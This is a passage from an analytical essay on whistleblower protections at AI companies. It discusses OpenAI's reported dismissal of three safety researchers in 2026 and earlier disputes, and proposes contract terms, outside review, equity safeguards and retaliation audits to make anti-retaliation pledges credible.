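In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). The word "accessing" may refer to Wang and the email. On 9 October, OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found the violations, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

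The company gave Huo slightly more detail, saying that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This could mean that each of them committed several violations, or only that the three committed several in total. For Wang, whether dismissal was a reasonable penalty could depend on which it was.

OpenAI also shared a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the leader wrote. The leader strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping models' reasoning readable and continuing to work with outside evaluators. If OpenAI wanted the same things, it had less reason to punish the researchers for asking, but a company can agree with a principle and still resent people who keep pointing out that it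 is falling short. Turner, Scorah and Koch note that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself said was harder to monitor.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. It may have good reasons, since a detailed statement could reveal the secrets it was trying to protect, expose private information about former staff, or lead to a defamation claim. But it could still give the three researchers a written explanation in private, as Balesni has publicly invited it to do.

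The researchers have not proved their side either. They published a four-page letter but have not released the chats with Greenblatt. They may not be able to, because disappearing messages are hard to recover whether they would help or hurt the researchers' case.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October to ask for more details (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. The letter had 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November.

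These are the right questions, but the lawmakers assumed part of the answer when they wrote that OpenAI had dismissed "apparent whistleblowers" for sharing information with a safety group. OpenAI denies that this was the reason, and the researchers deny sharing anything confidential.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly by early December. The letter was not a subpoena, so the company did not have to reply. OpenAI took three weeks to answer an earlier letter that Casar sent on 10 August about its security incidents. Casar called that answer insufficient because the company had not released the logs he asked for (Representative Casar's office, 2026). A reply about the dismissals might also have left out important details.

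It is also unclear whether any of the three has begun a legal claim. If they accepted OpenAI's arbitration terms, they could pursue one without the public hearing about it.

### Whether work with outside evaluators is protected

OpenAI's protection for reports to public authorities covers Congress, so a current employee could answer the lawmakers' questions herself. Reports to METR or Redwood are not covered, because both are private organisations. The policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct and makes no exception for safety researchers.

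Talking to METR was therefore permitted only as far as OpenAI had authorised it. Korbak had some authority as the technical contact, but its limits may have been difficult to apply. Senator Blumenthal, citing The New York Times, wrote to OpenAI that the company had set the terms of the audit, allowing data on only one week of the agents' operation and restricting other access (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026).

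A general accusation of mishandling information is hard to assess when the employee's job was to share some of it. Suppose an evaluator asked a technical contact whether the agents had behaved the same way a week earlier. A one-word answer would help the evaluator understand the data she already had, but it would also disclose something the company had chosen to leave out. The contact might think answering was part of the job, while the security team might call it a leak. OpenAI has not said that Korbak did anything like this.

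An employee can also break company rules through their choice of communication channel. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include "using non-approved communication channels" and the unauthorised use of alternative ones. An employee who discussed OpenAI's work with Greenblatt on Signal might have broken these rules even if the messages contained no secrets. Employees might reasonably want a private channel to talk with a researcher at another organisation. But disappearing messages remove the record that would show they had been careful, and a company investigating a leak can hardly ignore the use of such messages.

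The researchers' own account shows a larger gap in the pledge. Suppose OpenAI dismissed Balesni only because he talked too much to outside safety groups, and that he had removed every sensitive detail before sharing anything, as the letter says he did. Many people would call that retaliation. But the policy protects only concerns raised inside the company or with public authorities, so OpenAI could have treated him badly without breaking its published promise.

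Korbak might have a better argument under the policy, which also prohibits retaliation for "participating in an investigation". OpenAI probably had its own investigations of employee reports in mind, but it did not limit the phrase to those. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident was an investigation in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to help with it. He would still have to show that OpenAI dismissed him for participating, not for a breach he committed while doing so.

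All three could also point to their internal advocacy, because OpenAI promises to protect good-faith disagreement and tells staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions. If the company dismissed them because they had pressed it to keep Astra's reasoning readable, it broke the pledge even if their contact with METR was not protected.

Staff at other developers should get the limits in writing before speaking to an evaluator. If Ruth's employer asked her to brief METR, she should ask her employer which topics, documents and messaging apps were approved, and what to do when a question went beyond them.

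### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 also involved an alleged leak. OpenAI's main stated reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He says the document was harmless and that he sent it to three people. In a separate memo criticising OpenAI's security, he had warned that spies, particularly Chinese ones, could steal the company's models and methods. By his account in Mowshowitz's post, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and HR gave him an official warning for doing so.

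Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo. If so, this was a clear case of mixed motives, since the company had grounds to act over the document but chose the penalty because of the memo. Mowshowitz notes that Aschenbrenner had shared the document about six months earlier. That delay would look suspicious if OpenAI had known about the document all along, but not if it had only just found out. His account would be much stronger with a written record or a witness to what the company said.

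In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

In this case, the colleague who complained also has a claim to protection, because OpenAI's policy covers good-faith reports of discrimination as well as safety concerns. If the company had ignored a well-founded complaint because the accused executive had criticised a product, it would have failed the man who complained. But the company could also use a complaint as an excuse to remove a critic. An outsider would want to know whether he complained before or after the executive opposed the launch, whether he did so on his own initiative, and who judged the complaint.

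The three disputes involve five people who had raised concerns or worked closely with outside evaluators. That justifies looking harder at OpenAI's explanations, but it is weak evidence that any one of them is false. Journalists are much more likely to report the dismissal of a safety researcher than the dismissal of an engineer who leaked a product plan. Safety researchers also talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so they have more chances to break information rules, innocently or not. It would help to know how many people OpenAI dismissed for leaks over the same period and how many of them had never raised a concern.

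### The case for strict information rules

AI developers do face theft and espionage. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the indictment of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors alleged that he secretly worked for two companies in China while taking AI technology from Google.

More recently, around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with planting it. They also allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI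 employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). These are allegations, and OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

The Free Press Journal places the three dismissals after Alfozan's arrest, but the FBI arrested him on 9 October, eight days after OpenAI dismissed them. OpenAI seems to have found a listening device in its executives' meeting room the day before it dismissed the three people over sensitive information. The device cannot explain why OpenAI investigated them, because the company was already doing so over the Astra article, but it might help explain why OpenAI was unwilling to be lenient.

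There is a good argument for applying such rules even to people with honourable motives. A security team that finds disappearing messages to an outsider cannot easily tell a spy from a researcher seeking advice. If the company excused anyone who claimed to be acting for safety, a thief could claim that too. Leaked designs could also help a less careful developer build a dangerous model sooner. Aschenbrenner's own memo was about the danger of such theft.

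But this argument supports clear rules and serious investigations, not dismissal for every breach. A company can forbid unapproved apps and still only warn someone who used one to arrange a meeting. Rules about evaluators would not have stopped someone from hiding a recorder behind a television. The more kinds of ordinary behaviour a company treats as misconduct, the more easily it can find a breach by almost anyone it wants to remove. Strict rules therefore protect staff from retaliation only if the company enforces them evenly.

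### Evidence that could reveal the real reason

Timing is usually the first clue. If Ruth reported a missing test on Monday and her manager asked security to search her account on Tuesday, the search would look like a response to the report. If the search had begun the previous Friday, the report could not have caused the search, though it might still have affected the penalty.

Turner, Scorah and Koch emphasise a different kind of timing. On 12 September Altman said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after that. The sequence is embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of motive, because a company about to let in more outsiders also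 has a reason to become stricter about what its staff tell them.

It would be more useful to know when each researcher last challenged a decision and whether OpenAI first suspected them before or after that. The public accounts describe advocacy over a long period instead of a single report on a known date, so the timing is hard to interpret because any dismissal would have come soon after some disagreement.

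Written reasons from the day of the dismissal would help more. An employer that has to name the rule, the date and the document cannot easily change its story once it knows what the employee will say. OpenAI has been fairly consistent in public, always citing sensitive information. But Korbak says that OpenAI gave only his communication with METR as the reason, whereas the company later told NPR that the misconduct went further, and it did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune. Notes from Korbak's meeting with the head of safety could show whether he heard only part of the explanation or the company broadened it afterwards.

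The best evidence of selective enforcement is how OpenAI treated comparable breaches, such as whether it dismissed other people who used Signal for work or opened an email they should no longer have been able to see. The comparison should include people who had never raised a concern, and the breaches should be similarly serious. Sending a model design to a rival is not comparable to arranging lunch with an evaluator, even if both people used disappearing messages. OpenAI would also need to explain how it chose whose phones to check. Asking everyone who knew about Astra's design would support its account, but the case for retaliation would be much stronger if it asked only people known for arguing with management.

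It also matters who made the decision. A security chief who did not know what the three had argued for could hardly have punished them for it, but he might have relied on a manager who did know and described them as disloyal. An investigator would have to find out who proposed the inquiry, who recommended dismissal over a lesser penalty, and what each of them knew.

On the public evidence, OpenAI probably did not invent the leak inquiry to get rid of the three. The article was real, its contents were sensitive, and the researchers worked closely on the subject. Selective enforcement or mixed motives are much harder to rule out, because OpenAI has not shown that the alleged breaches were serious or that it punishes other people the same way for similar breaches. It also has not published evidence that any of the three broke a rule.

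### The effect on colleagues who stayed

The three researchers wrote that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Wang warned on X that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. She also said that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

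They have an interest in describing the harm as serious, and nobody has published a survey of the people who stayed. Insiders were still describing OpenAI's internal debates to journalists in November, so not all staff had stopped talking. There may still be a real loss, because someone may talk to a reporter anonymously but avoid objecting under her own name at work.

The dismissals could frighten people even if OpenAI was right to make them. An engineer who doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong can't tell how close she is to doing the same. She may stop answering METR's questions by message and send each one to a lawyer, who takes three days to reply. If an evaluator had ten follow-up questions and each depended on the previous answer, three weeks of access would not be enough. OpenAI would then learn less about its own models, even though the engineer had broken no rule and suffered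 no retaliation.

A company can reduce this damage without publishing secrets or private details. It could tell staff which rule the three broke, give an example of a conversation with an evaluator that is still acceptable, and confirm that people who promptly report their own mistakes will normally get a warning at most. If the dismissals really were about information and not dissent, OpenAI would lose very little by giving this guidance.

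## Terms that would make a pledge worth more

A credible commitment is a promise people can expect the promiser to keep even when it becomes inconvenient. A pledge is credible if the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it, or if someone outside the company decides whether the company broke it. Ruth's employer made its pledge when it wanted engineers to report problems, but it has to keep the pledge months later, when her report has delayed a launch and her manager wants her gone.

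Suppose dismissing Ruth would save the company $500,000 by avoiding arguments and delays. If she has a 20% chance of winning $600,000 from an arbitrator, the expected cost of dismissing her is $120,000, so the pledge does little to deter the company. If she could also recover her $7.5 million in unvested shares, and a better contract raised her chance of winning to 40%, the expected cost would be about $3.2 million. Gitau and colleagues also use the figure of $600,000, which they say would hardly matter to a company that spends $6 billion a year, or 10,000 times as much, on stock compensation.

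Ruth's manager would not pay the award himself, so the company also needs to give him a reason not to retaliate. WPAC's *Best Practices for Protecting Whistleblowers and Preventing and Addressing Retaliation* (2015), written by a committee that advised the US Department of Labor, recommends that managers' performance reviews reflect how they handle concerns. Gitau and colleagues propose prison terms for individuals who knowingly retaliate.

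### A right in the employment contract

The company could stop Ruth's offer letter from defeating the pledge by adding a one-page amendment. Whoever the letter authorises to change her at-will status would have to sign the amendment. It would let the company dismiss her for any lawful reason other than raising a concern in good faith. It would override the offer letter and any handbook disclaimer, and would still protect her after she left. The company could withdraw it for future reports but not for one she had already made.

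AIWI asks for part of this in its campaign for companies to publish their policies. It wants each company to state clearly that its policy creates individually enforceable rights, and who holds them.

Ruth would also need to be able to afford a claim. If a hearing costs $150,000, an employee who has lost a $30,000 bonus has little reason to bring even a strong claim unless she can recover her fees. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends that an employee recover her legal fees if she wins and never have to pay the company's if she loses. It also recommends that employers be barred from requiring arbitration before she can go to court. A company could write both terms into its contracts without waiting for a new law.

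The company would give up very little of its freedom to dismiss people, but it would face more claims, including some against managers who had done nothing wrong.

### Making the company prove its reason

Ruth would still find a contract right hard to enforce if she had to prove her manager's motive. The company could promise to accept the burden of proof that California's whistleblower statutes place on employers, and to do so for every good-faith concern, even one about a voluntary commitment.

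The exception in OpenAI's definition of retaliation, for honest feedback and performance management, would be a good place to start. A stronger version might read:

> We may still give you honest feedback and manage your performance after you raise a concern. If we lower your rating, cut your pay or take away significant work within 12 months, we must prove by clear and convincing evidence that we would have done the same if you had said nothing. We will compare you with colleagues who had similar results. If we cannot prove it, we will treat the decision as retaliation and reverse it.

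Under this wording, Ruth's manager could no longer defend her low rating just by calling it performance management. The company would have to explain why two colleagues who also missed deadlines got normal ratings. If she had missed six deadlines and they had missed one each, the company should have no trouble defending the rating.

The 12-month period should cover the employee's next annual review. But the company would sometimes lose a case in which it had acted honestly because a manager had kept poor notes. Managers would probably respond by documenting more problems, and staff who had never reported anything might find ordinary feedback more formal and less pleasant.

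### Written reasons and outside review

A company could also promise to give written reasons within five working days of any dismissal. The letter would name the rule, the date of the breach and the people who made the decision. The company could not add another reason later unless it discovered new facts. Such a letter would have given the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 specific claims to respond to. In Britain, employees who have worked for their employer long enough can already ask for written reasons, and the employer must provide them within 14 days.

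Written reasons take almost no effort to produce. The main danger is that the company's lawyers would write something too vague to be useful, such as "breach of trust".

Outside review would help Ruth while she still had her job. WPAC recommends that someone independent examine any proposed discipline for signs of retaliation and ask whether the company tried milder penalties first. Suppose the contract required this review for anyone who had reported a concern in the previous 12 months. A retired judge or employment lawyer would have ten working days to read the file, interview Ruth and her manager, and check how the company had treated similar breaches. The company could not dismiss her unless the reviewer agreed.

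Nuclear operators have used internal versions of this. Southern Nuclear promised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it would keep a process for considering an employee's protected reports before serious action such as dismissal, according to Conner & Winters' *Nuclear Employer Alert*. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, already had a review board meant to prevent retaliation. In 2018 a manager brought the board his plan to dismiss an employee. The company's lawyers considered her complaints about a colleague to be harassment. She lost her job, and the NRC later accused the company of retaliation. But the NRC withdrew the entire case in November 2021, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* (2021), so the case does not show that the board failed to prevent retaliation. It is also weak evidence about outside reviewers,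 because the board was internal.

An outside reviewer who depends on the company for work may hesitate to overrule it. Staff could help choose the reviewers, and the company could appoint each one for a fixed term it could not cut short. If a company proposed to dismiss 20 employees a year who had recently raised concerns, and each review cost $25,000, it would spend $500,000 a year, a fifteenth of what Ruth alone stands to lose. None of the eight developers that the Future of Life Institute scored in late 2025 earned points for letting staff appeal to an independent body, even over the outcome of an ordinary investigation.

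### Shares during and after a dispute

The company could agree to keep vesting Ruth's shares after a disputed dismissal and to hold them in an account that neither side could withdraw from until an arbitrator decided the case. After 14 months the account would hold about $3.5 million in shares at today's price. The shares would go to Ruth if she won and back to the company if she lost.

She would still have 16 months of vesting left, worth $4 million. Those shares could vest as usual if she returned to her job, or the contract could make them vest at once if she could not face going back. Gitau and colleagues support such "accelerated vesting", which they compare to the SEC's whistleblower rewards. They also want Congress to say explicitly that back pay includes equity, because courts disagree. In *Shah v. Skillz*, for example, a California court held that stock options were not wages.

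They warn that a remedy might cover only 20% to 30% of what an employee loses. By their figures, shares make up roughly half of an Anthropic engineer's pay, so if the share price triples, salary falls to about a quarter of the total.

Vesting everything at once would give Ruth shares for months she had not worked, possibly while another employer was paying her. That is too generous if the aim is only to compensate her. It is easier to justify as a deterrent, because some people who suffer retaliation never sue and others lose. If only half of the people who suffered retaliation won, the company would have to pay each winner twice her loss for its total payments to match the victims' total losses.

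These terms would also change Ruth's decision about whether to report. At a 10% extra risk of dismissal, her expected loss was $750,000 in shares. If she thought she would recover all her shares in 60% of retaliatory dismissals, her expected loss would fall to $300,000.

A former employee would also need a way to sell her shares. Sayidali and colleagues propose that Congress add one sentence making it unlawful retaliation to take back equity. That might not cover a company that lets her keep her shares but never invites her to sell them. A contract could guarantee everyone who leaves the same price, sales limit and priority as current staff. The guarantee would cover even people dismissed for misconduct, unless an arbitrator found that they had committed fraud.

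Current staff would bear most of the cost of guaranteeing former staff equal priority in share sales. Suppose buyers want $1 billion of shares, current staff offer $1.2 billion and former staff offer $300 million. If current staff come first, they sell 83% of what they offer and former staff sell nothing. With equal priority, both groups sell 67%. The guarantee would matter much less at a listed company such as Anthropic.

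### Legal advice before the report

A lawyer could help Ruth most before she reports the missing test. The company could pay for ten hours with an independent lawyer of her choice. If 50 employees a year each used all ten hours at $800 an hour, the company would pay $400,000 a year.

WPAC recommends unbiased, confidential advice on whistleblower rights and coping with the stress of reporting. Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. Their findings suggest that whistleblower programmes work better if they advise people who are thinking of coming forward, as well as protecting and rewarding them. But a study of people who became whistleblowers can't show how many others would have spoken up if they had talked to a lawyer.

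Employees would not trust the scheme if the company could see who used it, so an outside fund should pay the legal bills and tell the company only the total. The contract would also have to let Ruth describe confidential material to her lawyer, or she might break a confidentiality rule by asking for advice. AIWI already puts AI insiders in touch with lawyers who work for free and offers grants for their defence, but a small charity cannot replace a benefit available to every employee.

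### A year of checks and an audit of ratings

The Future of Life Institute's standard of 12 months' monitoring would work better if the company specified what to check. Someone outside Ruth's management chain could compare her projects, computing budget, model access and performance rating with those she had before the report, perhaps after three, six and 12 months. That might take five hours per person, and her manager would know that the checks were coming.

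A company should also check whether people who report concerns get worse ratings as a group. If 10% of staff normally get a low rating and 12 people reported concerns last year, the company would expect one or two low ratings among them. The table shows how likely each number of low ratings would be by chance, and how likely it would be if retaliation doubled the rate to 20%.

| Low ratings among 12 reporters | Chance at the normal 10% rate | Chance if retaliation doubles the rate |
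|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 34% | 73% |
| 3 or more | 11% | 44% |
| 4 or more | 2.6% | 21% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 7% |

Five low ratings would therefore be a strong reason to investigate, since luck alone would produce that many in only about one in 230 annual audits, or 0.4%. But that is not the probability that the managers are innocent. If most of the 12 came from a struggling team where 20% of people normally get low ratings, five or more would turn up by chance 7% of the time. The auditor should compare reporters with colleagues in similar jobs who had similar ratings the year before.

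Even a convincing result would not show which of the five managers had retaliated. One or two of the low ratings would probably have happened anyway, so someone would have to review each case.

The audit could also miss serious retaliation. If the company investigated only when it found five or more low ratings, it would miss a doubling of the rate of low ratings 93% of the time. Combining five years of results, for a total of 60 reporters, would help. The company could then investigate if it found 13 or more low ratings, which would happen by chance only 0.6% of the time, and it would catch a doubling 42% of the time. But those results would come too late to help Ruth with this year's bonus.

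The company also cannot look up employees who reported anonymously, because it does not have their names. An outside auditor could ask for their names through the anonymous reporting line and promise not to pass them on. The auditor should ask when they report, before anyone knows their ratings. Otherwise, reporters with bad ratings would be more likely to give their names, and retaliation would look more common than it was.

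### Publishing the results

Outsiders can't tell whether a pledge works unless the company publishes what happens to people who use it. AIWI wants companies to disclose how many reports and retaliation complaints they receive, how the cases end, and what percentage of reporters later leave. Companies would then have more reason to keep the pledge, because applicants and journalists could see a bad record. Some companies already publish data of this kind. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

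Anthropic is probably the closest to publishing data on its reporting system's usage and outcomes. According to AIWI, it was the first developer to commit publicly to monitoring its system, and it had earlier informally shared some information about the system's use. AIWI thought that if Anthropic published usage and outcomes, it would be the first AI company in the world to do so.

Low numbers of reports and complaints can be misleading. Suppose one company receives 40 reports and four retaliation complaints, upholds two of the complaints, and publishes these figures. Another receives three reports and no complaints. The second may treat people better, or its staff may be afraid to report. WPAC warns that rewarding managers for low numbers encourages them to suppress reports. A company should therefore also publish the results of an anonymous survey asking whether staff would feel safe raising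 a concern.

Small companies would have to be careful about confidentiality. If three employees had reported concerns and the company announced that two of them had received low ratings, colleagues could probably guess who they were. The company could instead publish combined totals for several years and let an outside auditor see the annual figures.

### Objections to stronger protection

Managers may worry that poor performers will report a concern just before a performance review to protect themselves, and some probably will. If outside review delayed a dismissal by a month, someone in Ruth's position would gain about $250,000 in shares, which would give her an incentive to invent a concern. The company could remove most of that incentive by cancelling any shares that vested during the outside review if the reviewer approved the dismissal. It could still dismiss her for bad work. Nuclear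 workers have had similar protection for years, and the federal regulations in the eCFR still allow employers to act against them for legitimate reasons. A manager who had written down the missed deadlines before the report would be in a strong position.

Security teams have a better objection, which is that they cannot wait ten working days if they think someone is stealing model weights. But the company could still cut off the employee's access within minutes and put her on paid leave, with her shares still vesting, while the reviewer examined the evidence. Morgan Lewis' *NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC's Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021) explains that, in the Tennessee Valley Authority case, a licensing board held that paid leave was not an adverse action where nobody presumed it would end in dismissal. The board did not say that paid leave could never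 be retaliation, and six months of it could badly damage an engineer's career, so the contract should limit how long the leave can last.

Reviewers might also need to see secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the trade-off between protecting people who disclose important information and protecting companies' trade secrets. Most of the evidence in a case like Ruth's would be ratings, messages and records of earlier discipline, which aren't technical. A dispute about leaked model designs would be harder because the reviewer would have to judge how sensitive the designs were. The company could have two or three vetted reviewers read the material on its premises and bring in a technical expert when necessary. This adds some risk of a leak, but companies already accept a similar risk when they show secrets to outside lawyers.

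Generous terms would probably attract weak reports, and Ganz and Koch's proposal would make this more likely because it protects people whatever their motives, as long as they reasonably believed what they reported. Suppose better terms raised the number of reports from 20 to 60 a year and the number of serious problems among them from 5 to 8. The proportion of serious reports would fall from 25% to 13%. If each report took 15 hours to check, the company would spend an extra 600 hours to find three more serious problems, or 200 hours for each. That would be a poor use of time if the problems were minor accounting errors, but well worth it if one of them was a failure to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.
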